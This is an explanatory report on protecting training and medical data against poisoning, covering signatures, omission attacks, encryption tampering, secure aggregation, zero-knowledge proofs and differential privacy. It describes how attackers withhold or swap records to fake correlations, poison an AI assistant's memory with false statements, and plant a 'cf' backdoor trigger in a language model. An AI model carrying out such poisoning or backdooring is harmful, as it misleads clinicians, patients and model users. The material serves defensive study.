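Even repeating the training in full proves only that the developer used the declared data. Berghoff notes that if the developer declares a poisoned dataset and trains on it, the inspection succeeds. Someone therefore still has to examine the data itself for poisoning.

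### Government guidance and law

The joint guidance from NSA and its partners combines most of these methods. It recommends that an organisation sign a dataset when it arrives and keep a signed, append-only history of every change. Whoever makes a revision should sign it, so that investigators can later see whose key approved it. Before each training run, the organisation should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database. The guidance allows old material to be deleted when necessary. A hospital, for example, could remove the contents of a patient's record but keep its number and hash to show that the record once existed.

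The guidance also suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data, but a supplier can honestly certify a dataset with an undiscovered planted correlation. Pages collected from across the web often have no original version to hash or sign. For these pages, the guidance suggests trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites, which would force an attacker to alter many sites instead of one.

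Unlike these recommendations, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding law for high-risk AI systems, including many medical ones. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning, but the article does not prescribe hashes, signatures or any other method. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

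### Signed but false

A valid signature shows that a record has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the record was true. If a doctor enters a stroke that never happened, the hospital's system will sign the entry like any other, and the Merkle tree, the ledger and the snapshots will all preserve it. Surgisphere, whose hospital data nobody could verify, could have signed every record in its database. The signatures would have confirmed to its customers that the data came from Surgisphere, but not that it was accurate.

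Signatures make an insider easier to trace. If investigators catch a clerk entering one false outcome, they can list everything else the clerk signed. Signatures help less if the clerk used a colleague's account.

A better protection is to have different people sign related facts. If the pharmacy signs each prescription it fills and the laboratory signs each scan result, a dishonest doctor can invent a stroke but cannot produce the laboratory's signature for the scan. The hospital can then look for strokes without a signed scan and drug entries without a signed prescription. This doesn't help with facts that only one person observes, such as how much pain a patient reports.

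In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured how much it helps to know where data came from when the data is false. The test used a memory system for AI assistants, which stores statements from past conversations and retrieves them to answer later questions. For each of 120 questions, Karunanidhi added three ordinary sentences that gave a wrong answer, for example that a user had 15 playlists instead of 20. These 360 statements made up 1.2% of the stored material and lowered the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of the false statements, because nothing else was wrong with them.

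The system also labelled each statement by the channel it came from and ranked statements from untrusted channels lower. At the default setting this had no measurable effect, because the false statements resembled the expected questions so closely that the similarity raised their rank more than the label lowered it. With a heavier penalty, accuracy recovered to 70% in a test where most of the untrusted material was harmless. But when the correct answers had also come through an untrusted channel, the system stopped retrieving them and accuracy fell to 4%.

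A hospital that gives less weight to records from small clinics could have the same problem. It would be better protected against a dishonest clinic, but it might learn nothing about a disease that only small clinics treat. The hospital can use a record's origin to decide how carefully to check it, but it still needs other evidence to check it against.

### Leaving records out

An attacker can also create a false correlation by withholding records, even if all the remaining records are true and correctly signed. In the 10,000-patient table, 500 of the 5,000 patients who did not take the drug had a stroke. If an attacker withholds the records of 64 of these 500, the risk of stroke appears to be 10% with the drug and 8.8% without it. Chi-square is then 3.96, just above the threshold of 3.84.

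The false effect grows as the attacker withholds more patients, but so do the changes in the totals. The attacker can keep the share of patients on the drug at 50% and the share with a stroke at 10% by also leaving out patients who had no stroke:

| Patients withheld | Risk with drug | Risk without | Share on the drug | Share with a stroke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 10% | 8.8% | 50.3% | 9.4% |
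| 345 | 10% | 3.3% | 51.8% | 6.8% |
| 580, mixed | 10.6% | 9.4% | 50% | 10% |
| 3,333, mixed | 15% | 5% | 50% | 10% |

Of the 580 patients, 58 had a stroke without taking the drug, 290 took the drug and had no stroke, and 232 neither took the drug nor had a stroke. A recipient who expects about 10,000 records might notice that 580 are missing, but one who doesn't know how many to expect has no reason to be suspicious, because the share of patients who took the drug and the share who had a stroke are both exactly right.

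In *Deception by Omission*, Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) studied attacks of this kind on causal structure learning, the attempt to work out from data which variables directly cause which others. The resulting model is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The attacker supplies the data and knows all of it, but because the sources have signed their data, the attacker can only hide entries, not change or invent them. An independent auditor may compare the finished model with other data, so the attacker tries to remove one arrow while keeping the model as close as possible to the truth.

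This attacker can blank a single entry without affecting the rest of the row. If a hospital puts one signature on each complete record, blanking an entry invalidates the signature, so the attacker has to withhold the whole record. The danger is greater when each value has its own signature, as with readings from separate sensors.

One of their two methods is rejection sampling. The attacker chooses a false joint distribution q to replace the true one, p, and keeps each combination of values x visible with the probability

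[q(x)/p(x)] / (largest value of q/p)

Combinations that are too common for the false distribution disappear more often, so the entries that remain look like a random sample from it. Suppose the drug really does triple the risk of stroke, and the attacker wants to hide this:

| | True count | False target | q/p | Share kept | Entries left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug, stroke | 750 | 500 | 0.67 | 33% | 250 |
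| Drug, no stroke | 4,250 | 4,500 | 1.06 | 53% | 2,250 |
| No drug, stroke | 250 | 500 | 2.00 | 100% | 250 |
| No drug, no stroke | 4,750 | 4,500 | 0.95 | 47% | 2,250 |

Both groups now have a 10% risk. The attacker has blanked the drug and stroke entries of 5,000 patients but left their ages and other details in place, so the table still has 10,000 rows.

Analysts usually deal with gaps by assuming that whether an entry is missing depends only on entries that are still visible. The attacker exploits this assumption by choosing which entries to hide based on the hidden values themselves. Koyuncu and colleagues prove that if the attacker leaves the other relations in the data unchanged, an analyst who makes this assumption and has unlimited data will find that the false model fits as well as any model can.

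Blanking half of two columns is easy to notice, so their other method trains a small neural network to choose which entries to hide and penalises it for hiding many. They tested both methods against several causal learning algorithms, each time trying to remove one arrow. For comparison, they hid the same amount of data at random.

| Data | Method | Entries hidden | Arrow removed by the attack | Arrow removed by random gaps |
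| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 simulated variables, 1,000 records | Neural network | 40% of two columns | 100% of trials | 0% |
| 6 simulated variables, 50,000 records | Rejection sampling | 70% of two columns | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 11 variables measured in cells, 853 records | Neural network | 51% of three columns | 70–100% | 15–100% |

The ranges show how much the outcome depended on the analyst's algorithm. In the six-variable test, the attack always succeeded against MissDAG but succeeded in only 5% of trials against MissPC, though both algorithms are designed for data with gaps. With so much data missing, random gaps also removed the arrow in some MissDAG settings. In the cell data, the arrow was absent from every MissPC trial with random gaps, but MissPC probably would not have found it in the complete data either.

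The simulated three-variable test is the clearest evidence that choosing which entries to hide can mislead an analyst when the number of gaps alone would not. None of the three tests was designed to create a false arrow, although some appeared in the cell data as a side effect. Omission can also create a chosen correlation, as the 10,000-patient table shows. The attacks hid so many entries, nearly 14% of the whole table in the cell data, that a careful analyst would ask why.

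### Checking that nothing is missing

To detect omissions, the recipient has to know which records should be there. The simplest way is for the hospital to number patients in order of admission and include each patient's number in the signed record. If an attacker withholds 64 patients, the recipient can then see that 64 numbers are missing. The recipient also needs a signed total, because withholding the last 64 patients would leave no gap in the numbering.

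Someone other than the attacker has to number the records, because a dishonest clinic that numbers its own patients can leave some out before it starts counting. An admissions office could do the numbering instead, or an insurer could supply its own count of the clinic's patients. A sensor can include a counter in each signed reading, so that a company that passes the readings on cannot drop one unnoticed.

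Recipients often get only part of a database, such as the records of all patients admitted in March. A hospital can use a Merkle tree to prove that such an extract is complete if it sorted the records by admission date before building the tree. It supplies the March records along with the last one from February and the first one from April. If these records are all consecutive in the tree, no March record is missing. The proof works only for the column used to sort the records. To prove that it has supplied the records of every patient over 80, the hospital would need a second tree, sorted by age.

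The hospital can also commit to the whole dataset by publishing the signed root of the tree and the number of records before anyone analyses them. When it later discloses the records, it cannot drop any without contradicting the published root. Ideally, the hospital should do this before the outcomes are known. If it publishes a list of all 10,000 patients, with their drug entries, when they join a study, nobody can yet pick out the 64 untreated patients who will have a stroke. An attacker could still leave out untreated patients who seem likely to have one, such as the oldest, but this is less precise and would make the ages of the two groups differ.

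Patients also disappear from honest studies when they move away or withdraw their consent, so gaps do not prove an attack. But an analyst who knows how many records are missing can work out how much they could change the result. If 64 of 10,000 are missing, the analyst can add 64 imaginary patients who had a stroke without taking the drug. This makes the two risks equal, so the finding depends entirely on the missing records. If the table instead showed risks of 15% and 5%, the same 64 patients would raise the lower risk only to about 6.2%, and the drug would still look dangerous.

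## What encryption and secret computation do for integrity

Encryption stops outsiders from reading the stroke table, but stopping them from changing it takes separate protection. Computer scientists worked this out in the 1970s, when they wrote rules for who may read and change military files.

### Two access models with opposite rules

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out a mathematical model of confidentiality. In the form that became standard, every person, program and file has a security level. People may read files only at their own level or below, so a clerk cannot open secret files. They may write only to files at their own level or above, so a program with access to secrets cannot copy them into a public file. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Ken Biba wrote for the US Air Force, reversed both rules to protect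 files against improper changes:

| | Bell-LaPadula (confidentiality) | Biba (integrity) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading allowed | At one's own level or below | At one's own level or above |
| Writing allowed | At one's own level or above | At one's own level or below |
| Information can flow | Only upward | Only downward |

Suppose the stroke table is confidential and a receptionist has the lowest clearance. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, the receptionist cannot read the table but may add false stroke records to it, because adding data to a more secret table does not leak a secret. Under the Biba rules, a low-ranking user may read the hospital's most trusted records but not change them. Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* give a reason for the difference, which is that a person has to read a secret before leaking it but can introduce bad data without reading anything.

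A hospital that wants both protections can apply both sets of rules, but it then needs two separate labels for each person and file, as Young notes in *Modeling Integrity*. With a single label for both purposes, people could read and write only at their own level. Separate labels also suit the data better. A patient's unchecked answers on a web form may be highly confidential but not very reliable, while a published table of drug doses is reliable but not secret.

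Biba's strict rule is hard to apply to machine learning. A training program trusted to produce a clinical model could not read the web forms, or anything else of lower integrity. MITRE acknowledged that the rule makes many files inaccessible and described looser alternatives. One lets a program read anything but makes it responsible for checking what it reads, which is roughly how developers train models today. Another only keeps a record of possible corruption. Whenever a program reads a file, the program's level becomes

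min(level of the program, level of the file)

and any file it then changes can rank no higher than that. A model trained on nine checked tables and one web form would have the level of the web form. This tells a doctor that unreliable data could have affected the model, but not whether it did. A model trained on pages from across the web would always get the lowest level, so the label would not help anyone choose between two such models.

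### Changing an encrypted value without the key

Many encryption methods let an attacker change a value without being able to read it. A stream cipher uses a secret key to generate a sequence of random-looking bits, called the keystream. It flips each data bit that lines up with a 1 in the keystream and leaves the other bits unchanged. Applying the same keystream again restores the original data.

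Computers usually store the character "1" as 00110001 and "9" as 00111001, which differ only in the fifth bit. If an attacker flips the fifth bit of the encrypted "1", the hospital will decrypt it as "9":

| Step | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Original character, "1" | 00110001 |
| Keystream | 01101010 |
| Encrypted character | 01011011 |
| After the attacker flips the fifth bit | 01010011 |
| Decrypted with the same keystream, "9" | 00111001 |

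The attacker needs to know where the character is and what it was, but not the key or the keystream. The same flip would turn a "2" into a colon, which most databases would reject in a column of numbers.

An attacker needs even less to corrupt a yes-or-no column. The characters "0" and "1" differ only in their last bit, so flipping that bit in every entry of the drug column swaps the patients recorded as taking the drug with those recorded as not taking it. Suppose the drug triples the risk of stroke, from 5% to 15%. After the flips, it appears to cut the risk from 15% to 5%. The table still shows 5,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 strokes, so neither marginal distribution has changed, and the attacker has not learned any patient's treatment. The attack is crude, because every entry in the column is now wrong and a nurse who compared one patient's entry with the paper file would notice.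 It would also change the total in any column that was not evenly split.

Block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks, can have a similar weakness. In a common method called cipher block chaining, decryption combines each block with the encrypted block before it. Flipping a bit in one encrypted block scrambles that block when it is decrypted and flips the corresponding bit in the next one. Microsoft's *Integrity checks with EncryptByKey* describes this weakness in an encryption function in SQL Server, the company's database software. Unless the programmer turns on an optional check, an attacker may be able to control some bits of the decrypted value.

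Encrypting a whole disk does even less to prevent tampering. Willison writes in *encryption at rest* that it protects against someone who gets hold of the disk while the power is off, and little else. While the database is running, the system decrypts entries for any program allowed to read them and encrypts whatever an authorised program writes. An intruder with a stolen password can therefore change a diagnosis as if the disk were not encrypted.

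### Authenticated encryption

Authenticated encryption hides a value and also detects changes to it. The hospital's program stores each encrypted entry with a message authentication code, or tag. Before decrypting the entry, the program recalculates the tag and reports an error if the result differs from the stored tag. In the stream cipher example, the flipped bit would produce a different tag, so the program would reject the entry instead of showing a "9". A 128-bit tag has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

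The attacker can still destroy an entry by overwriting it with random bits, and the hospital will need a backup to restore it. If the analyst drops the entries that fail the check, this damage could also bias the analysis. Damaging the records of 64 suitable patients would then create the same false correlation as withholding them.

A valid tag, like a signature, shows only that a program with the key produced the entry, not that the entry is true. An intruder who takes over that program can get valid tags for any value. The key must therefore be kept from anyone who can write directly to the database, such as its administrator or an outside company that hosts it.

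### Moving encrypted cells between rows

Even if every entry has a valid tag, an attacker can move entries from one row to another. Microsoft's *ENCRYPTBYKEY (Transact-SQL)* gives the example of a payroll table in which job titles are readable and salaries are encrypted. Anyone allowed to change the table can copy the chief financial officer's encrypted salary into the row of an assistant in the copy room. The attacker doesn't know either salary but can guess from the job titles which is higher. The copied value decrypts correctly because the payroll software encrypted it.

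Willison passes on an example from the security engineer Scott Arciszewski in which the same trick exposes another person's data. Bob has access to an insurance company's database and copies Alice's encrypted data over his own record. When he logs in to the company's website as himself, the site decrypts Alice's data for him. The failure to protect the data from changes therefore also breaks its confidentiality.

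If the stroke column is encrypted, an attacker can try the same swap that created the false correlation in the stroke table, exchanging the cells of a patient on the drug and a patient who did not take it. But the swap works only if the patient on the drug had no stroke and the other patient had one, and encryption hides which patients had strokes.

If an attacker picks the pairs at random, each swap has a 9% chance of raising the apparent risk, a 9% chance of lowering it, and an 82% chance of exchanging identical values. Random swaps therefore can't push the correlation in a chosen direction, but they can erase a real one. If the drug really triples the risk, so that 15% of the patients who took it had a stroke and only 5% of the others did, each random swap lowers the number of strokes recorded in the drug group by 0.1 on average. The two groups would have about equal risks after 2,500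 random swaps, which affect half of all patients, while an attacker who could read the column would need only 250 swaps.

In practice, an attacker can often guess some of the hidden values from other columns. Suppose the table shows which patients stayed on the neurology ward, 60% of whom had a stroke, compared with 4% of everyone else. The attacker exchanges the cells of neurology patients who did not take the drug with those of drug patients from other wards. Each swap adds 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56 strokes to the drug group on average. More generally, if k correct swaps would be enough, an attacker who has to guess needs about

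k / (r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the stroke rate among the patients whose cells move into the drug group and r₀ is the rate among those whose cells move out. For the stroke table this gives:

| What the attacker knows about the stroke column | Swaps for a significant result | Swaps for risks of 15% and 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every value | 30 | 250 |
| Only who stayed on the neurology ward | About 54 | About 446 |
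| Nothing | No reliable number | No reliable number |

One readable column with a good clue therefore gives the attacker most of what the encryption was supposed to hide.

Encrypted values can also reveal what they stand for. If the database stores "yes" and "no" without padding them to the same length, the encrypted "yes" is one character longer, which shows who had a stroke. Some databases use deterministic encryption, which always encrypts the same value in the same way, so that staff can search for matching entries without decrypting the column. Google's *Enkripsi Diautentikasi Deterministik dengan Data Terkait (Deterministik AEAD)*, a guide for programmers, warns that an attacker can then see when two values are equal. The stroke column would contain only two different encrypted values, one appearing 9,000 times and the other 1,000 times. Anyone who knows that most patients don't have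 strokes could tell which is which. In the evenly split drug column, the frequencies would not help, but knowing one patient's treatment would reveal everyone's.

### Binding a cell to its place

As with signed entries, the usual defence is to make the tag cover each cell's location as well as its value. Authenticated encryption allows this through associated data, which the tag covers but the encryption does not hide. Google's *Encriptación autenticada con datos asociados (AEAD)* gives the example of a medical history tied to a user's ID. If the hospital ties a stroke entry to patient 4,217 and an attacker moves it to patient 88, the software calculates the tag with the number 88, gets a different result and does not decrypt the entry.

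Google's *I want to bind ciphertext to its context* recommends binding each ciphertext to both its row and its column. If the drug and stroke entries are encrypted with the same key and tied only to the patient, an attacker could swap them. A patient who took the drug and had no stroke would then be recorded as having had a stroke without taking the drug.

SQL Server's older method encrypts the data together with a hash of an identifying value, such as the ID assigned to a card number, and decryption fails if the identifier no longer matches. Microsoft recommends an identifier that never changes, because a hospital could otherwise lose access to its own data. For example, if two hospitals use patient numbers as identifiers and then merge and renumber their patients, they have to decrypt every entry with the old number and encrypt it again with the new one.

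Binding entries to rows also conflicts with searching. Deterministic encryption makes searching possible by giving two patients with a stroke identical encrypted entries, but those entries will differ if they also depend on the patient's number. A hospital that wants to keep the search can bind entries only to the column, but an attacker can then swap them between patients.

The hospital must protect every column that matters, including those that are not secret. If it encrypts and binds only the stroke entries, the attacker can swap drug entries instead and produce the same four counts. The software can calculate a tag for a readable column without encrypting it. Binding doesn't detect a deleted row or an older entry that an attacker puts back in the same cell, so the hospital still needs the signed totals and version numbers that protect signed records.

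### Calculating with data that nobody can see

With ordinary encryption, people must decrypt data before they can use it. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result, which only the holder of the key can read. In secure multi-party computation, several organisations calculate a joint result, such as a model trained on all their records, without showing each other the records.

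Homomorphic encryption is designed to allow changes to encrypted data. If the hospital's cloud provider can add encrypted numbers, it can usually also add an encrypted 1 to the number of strokes. An ordinary authentication tag would prevent this, but also the calculations the hospital wants. The hospital therefore needs a separate proof that the provider performed the right calculation.

Secure aggregation is a simpler method for adding up contributions in federated learning, where each participant sends changes to a shared model. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 50, 40 and 60 strokes and want to know only the total. A and B agree on the random number 17, which A adds to its count and B subtracts. A and C do the same with 5, and B and C with 30. The hospitals then send the coordinator:

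- A: 50 + 17 + 5 = 72
- B: 40 − 17 + 30 = 53
- C: 60 − 5 − 30 = 25

The random numbers cancel out, so the total of 150 is correct. Real systems draw the random numbers from such a large range that a single message reveals nothing about the count behind it. A model's changes are a long list of numbers, and the method applies to each in the same way.

Secure aggregation makes poisoning harder to find because the coordinator sees only the pooled figures, not each hospital's contribution. In the earlier example of ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each, the dishonest hospital was exposed by leaving out one hospital at a time. The coordinator cannot do this with only the pooled figures.

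The dishonest hospital can also send numbers that no real hospital could have. The other nine hospitals together contribute 450 strokes among patients on the drug and 450 among the rest. If the dishonest one submits 550 and −450, the pooled table shows 1,000 strokes with the drug and none without it. The totals are still correct, and no one sees the negative number.

### Poisoning that reveals other people's records

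A dishonest participant may use poisoned data to learn other participants' secrets. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who adds false examples once, then queries the finished model to find out whether a certain record was in its training data. This could reveal a person's diagnosis if, for example, the training data is a medical database in which every patient has the same disease.

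An attacker who can add training records can sometimes find out whether a certain patient is in the data. One example uses a model that classifies each case by a majority vote among the five most similar training records. The attacker adds four copies of the patient's record, two with the right label and two with the wrong one, and a fifth record that is almost identical and has the wrong label. If the patient is in the data, there are five exact copies, and the right label wins by three votes to two. If not, the attacker's five records are the only ones that vote, and the wrong label wins by three to two. As long as no other record is nearly identical to the patient's, the attacker can tell with certainty from the model's answer whether the patient was included.

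Poisoning also helped attackers against neural networks, though the results were less clear-cut. On a standard set of small photographs, attackers who accepted one false alarm in 1,000 could identify 7% of the images used in training. Adding eight poisoned examples for a chosen image raised this to 59%. In another test, Tramèr and colleagues hid a six-digit number in the training text of a language model. Finding the number took a median of 9,018 guesses without poisoning and 230 with 64 poisoned sentences.

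Secure multi-party computation keeps records secret during training, but it does not prevent a participant from poisoning the data so that the finished model reveals more about the other participants' records. This is because the attacker follows the protocol correctly and only chooses false data to contribute. When a few organisations train a model together, one of them may supply half of the data. An attacker with that much control lowered the error rate of guesses about everyone else's records by a factor of eight.

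### Proving something about a hidden number

To keep out impossible contributions, the coordinator can require a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing the number. For example, a hospital can prove that its stroke count is between 0 and 511 by writing the count as nine binary digits and proving for each digit b that

b(b − 1) = 0

Only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation, and nine binary digits cannot represent −450 or 550. If the hospital also proves that 500 minus its count fits in nine binary digits, the upper limit on the count becomes 500, the number of its patients in each group.

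Such proofs greatly reduce what the dishonest hospital can do, but they do not make it honest:

| What the hospital has to prove | Strokes it submits, with and without the drug | Pooled risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 550 and −450 | 20% and 0% |
| Each count is between 0 and 500 | 500 and 0 | 19% and 9% |
| Also, the two counts add up to at most 100 | 100 and 0 | 11% and 9% |

A proof that a value lies within a range does not show that the value is true, so the last submission passes every check even though it assigns half of its strokes to the wrong patients.

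Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced in 2017, makes such checks fast enough for large surveys. Each participant splits a contribution into random-looking parts and sends one to each of several servers, which together check that the parts form a valid contribution. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh reported that this slowed the servers by a factor of 5.7 compared with collecting the data openly, whereas conventional zero-knowledge proofs slowed them by a factor of 267. Prio keeps the data secret if at least one server is honest, but a single dishonest server could still falsify the statistics.

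Checking a model takes more computation than checking survey answers because each contribution is much longer. If a model has a million parameters and each change takes 16 binary digits, the simplest kind of proof requires checking 16 million digits from every hospital in every round of training. RoFL, published by Hidde Lycklama and colleagues in 2023, adds to secure aggregation a proof that each hospital's changes are within a size limit. The researchers found that such limits stop some severe attacks but are not a complete defence. EIFFeL, published by Amrita Roy Chowdhury and colleagues in 2022, lets the participants agree on a more general test and leaves out contributions that fail it. With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, it took 2.4 seconds per round to train a model to recognise handwritten digits, and the model was as accurate as one trained without poisoning. A model for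 medical images would normally have far more parameters and take longer.

A limit on size works best against attackers who want a large effect quickly. If each of ten hospitals may change a parameter by at most 1 per round, one dishonest hospital can shift the average by at most 0.2, which it does by sending −1 when an honest hospital would have sent 1. But a hospital that trains on a mildly poisoned table may send changes no larger than anyone else's, and these will pass the size check in every round.

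To support the claim that its hidden data are true, a hospital would have to link them to evidence from someone else. For example, it could prove, without revealing any scan results, that it calculated its count only from results that an independent laboratory had signed. This would exclude invented strokes, provided the laboratory was honest and its keys were safe. It would also require more computation, because the hospital would have to prove that it checked every signature.

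### What secrecy denies the attacker

Secrecy also makes many attacks harder. The associative poisoning that Mohus and colleagues describe assumes the attacker knows the training data, and an attacker who wants to delete the most influential records has to know which ones they are. In the encrypted stroke column, an attacker without any clues needs ten times as many swaps to hide a real effect and can't reliably create a false one. Because blind attackers have to change so many records, the hospital is also more likely to find an altered one in a random inspection.

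Adding records requires much less knowledge than editing existing ones. An attacker who can submit records to the encrypted database doesn't need to read any of the others to add invented patients who took the drug and had a stroke. The attacker can also add a few more to allow for chance differences between the groups. So encryption does more to prevent precise edits than false contributions.

An attacker may also be able to learn about the data from the model itself. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023) describes attackers who start with no knowledge of a model and study it by sending inputs and observing the outputs. An attacker can see whether the planted correlation is growing by querying the hospital's model about two patients who differ only in whether they took the drug. Limiting access to the model would prevent this, but it would also prevent independent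 researchers from testing it for poisoning.

Cavallaro and De Cristofaro describe a general tension between sharing data and models for transparency and keeping them confidential. Who benefits from secrecy depends on who has access. Encryption that keeps out an intruder and lets in the hospital's auditors mostly helps the hospital, but if a suspect holds the only key, encryption protects the suspect.

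### The Surgisphere affair

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were trying as treatments for COVID-19. It reported more deaths among hospital patients who received the drugs, based on a database that the company Surgisphere said it had compiled from hospitals around the world. CRST Europe reported that the World Health Organization paused its hydroxychloroquine trials after the study appeared. The Pulitzer Center notes that only one of the study's four authors, Surgisphere founder Sapan Desai, had accessed the primary data.

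When other researchers questioned the data, Desai's three co-authors arranged an independent review, with his consent, to establish where the data came from, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the analysis. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) reports that Surgisphere would not hand over the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit, saying this would violate client agreements and confidentiality requirements. The reviewers withdrew, and on 5 June the three co-authors retracted the study because they could no longer vouch for the data.

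The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published a second study based on Surgisphere's data, on heart disease and COVID-19 deaths. According to its retraction notice, *Retraction* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020), not all the authors had been given access to the raw data, and the data could not be made available to an outside auditor. Desai signed this notice but not the one in *The Lancet*. The World Health Organization said it would resume its trials.

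Neither notice establishes that anyone invented the records. Hospitals often forbid companies to pass on patient data, so Surgisphere's explanation could have been true, but a company with a fabricated database could have given the same one. Without the data, the reviewers could not tell whether the database was real.

Secret computation could have met only part of the objection. The reviewers could have repeated the analysis on encrypted records and confirmed that the published death rates followed from them, but invented records would have passed the same check. To find out whether the patients existed, the reviewers needed evidence from the hospitals. If Surgisphere had named its clients, a hospital could have confirmed that it had supplied data, and for how many patients, without identifying any of them.

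*The Lancet* responded by requiring authors to certify that more than one of them has accessed and verified the underlying data. A second author may notice impossible values or totals that do not add up. But if the company gives both authors the same well-made false table, neither will find anything wrong without contacting the hospitals.

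## Differential privacy and poisoning

Encryption hides stored records, but a published result can still reveal something about one of them. If a hospital publishes a running count of its stroke patients and the count rises by one on the day a man is admitted, a neighbour who knows he was admitted can guess that he had a stroke. Differential privacy prevents such guesses by adding a measured amount of randomness to each result, so that no single record makes much difference to it. This also limits how much a single false record can distort the result.

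### From one record to many

Take two databases, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomised analysis M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ exp(ε) × P[M(D′) in S]

where exp(ε) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power ε. With ε at 0.1, exp(ε) is 1.105, so changing one patient's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy and requires more randomness.

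The hospital can add random noise to the number of strokes among patients on the drug before publishing it. The probability of the noise falls by a factor of exp(ε) with each step away from zero. Changing one record changes the true count by at most 1, so it can't make any published number more than exp(ε) times as likely. When ε is 0.1, the published count is within 30 of the true count about 95% of the time.

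Now suppose an attacker changes k records, one after another. Each change multiplies the probability of any result by at most exp(ε), so together they multiply it by at most exp(kε). If a model trained on the clean data had a 1% chance of advising against the drug, the limits with ε at 0.1 are:

| Records changed | Largest factor | Largest possible chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
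| 20 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |
| 40 | 55 | 55% |
| 50 | 148 | 99.3% |

For 50 records, the guarantee sets no useful limit. The factor alone would allow a chance of 148%. The 99.3% comes from applying the same rule to the opposite outcome, whose chance cannot fall below 0.99/148, or 0.7%.

This calculation does not depend on the size of the database, so 50 records weaken the guarantee as much in a table of a million patients as in a table of a thousand. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the general rule for tests that choose between two explanations of the data. A private test on n records also withstands false records up to a share proportional to 1/(nε), so the number it withstands is fixed for any given ε.

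The guarantee is stronger for results that were already very unlikely. If the chance of a wrong answer was one in a billion, an attacker who changes 161 records can raise it to at most 1%. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) relies on this effect. When a private method almost never fails on clean data, its privacy alone also protects it against a small share of people whose data is entirely false.

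However, the noise does not correct false data. After 250 swaps, the stroke table shows 750 strokes among patients on the drug instead of 500. The hospital would most likely publish a number between 720 and 780, and readers would still conclude that the drug is dangerous. After 30 swaps, the count is only 530, so the noise could hide the false effect, but it could equally hide a real effect of that size.

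### The original analysis

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proposed differential privacy as a general defence against poisoning. They measured how far an attacker is from success by a cost, such as the squared distance between the trained model and the one the attacker wants. They proved that changing k records can reduce the average cost to no less than exp(−kε) times its original value. To divide it by τ, the attacker therefore has to change at least

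k = (1/ε) ln τ

records, rounded up. With ε at 0.1, it takes at least seven records to halve the cost and 24 to cut it to a tenth. This holds even if the attacker knows all the training data and the training method, but not the random numbers that the program will draw.

Neural networks usually get a weaker form of differential privacy, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side of the definition. Under this form, Ma and colleagues could no longer rule out that an attacker who controls enough records could reduce the cost to zero.

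Ma and colleagues also attacked private models in experiments. One was a regression that rated 1,598 red wines, with ε at 1. The attacker wanted it to give one of the worst wines a high rating, and changing 100 records raised the predicted rating substantially. The theorem allows this, because exp(100) is too large to set a practical limit. In all the experiments, the attacks achieved less than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether private training is safer than they had proved or whether a better attack exists.

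### What private training does to a backdoor

To make a neural network differentially private, developers usually limit each record's effect on the model at every training step, shrinking any change above a fixed size (called clipping), and then add noise to the total. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) tested clipping without noise, which gives no formal privacy guarantee. Strong clipping reduced the success rate of a targeted attack from 46.58% to 9.33% on a logistic regression and from 50% to 21% on an image classifier.

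Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, tested the full method on a language model with 3 billion parameters. The model learned to tell positive from negative film reviews using 67,349 examples. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of them and gave them all the same label. The table shows how often the trigger then produced that label:

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
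| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

Private training therefore stopped an attack with 67 examples but gave no protection against one with 3,367. It also made the model less accurate on ordinary reviews. The model classified 95.8% of them correctly without poisoning or private training. With private training and the largest attack, it classified 93.8% correctly at ε = 8 and 88.1% at ε = 1.

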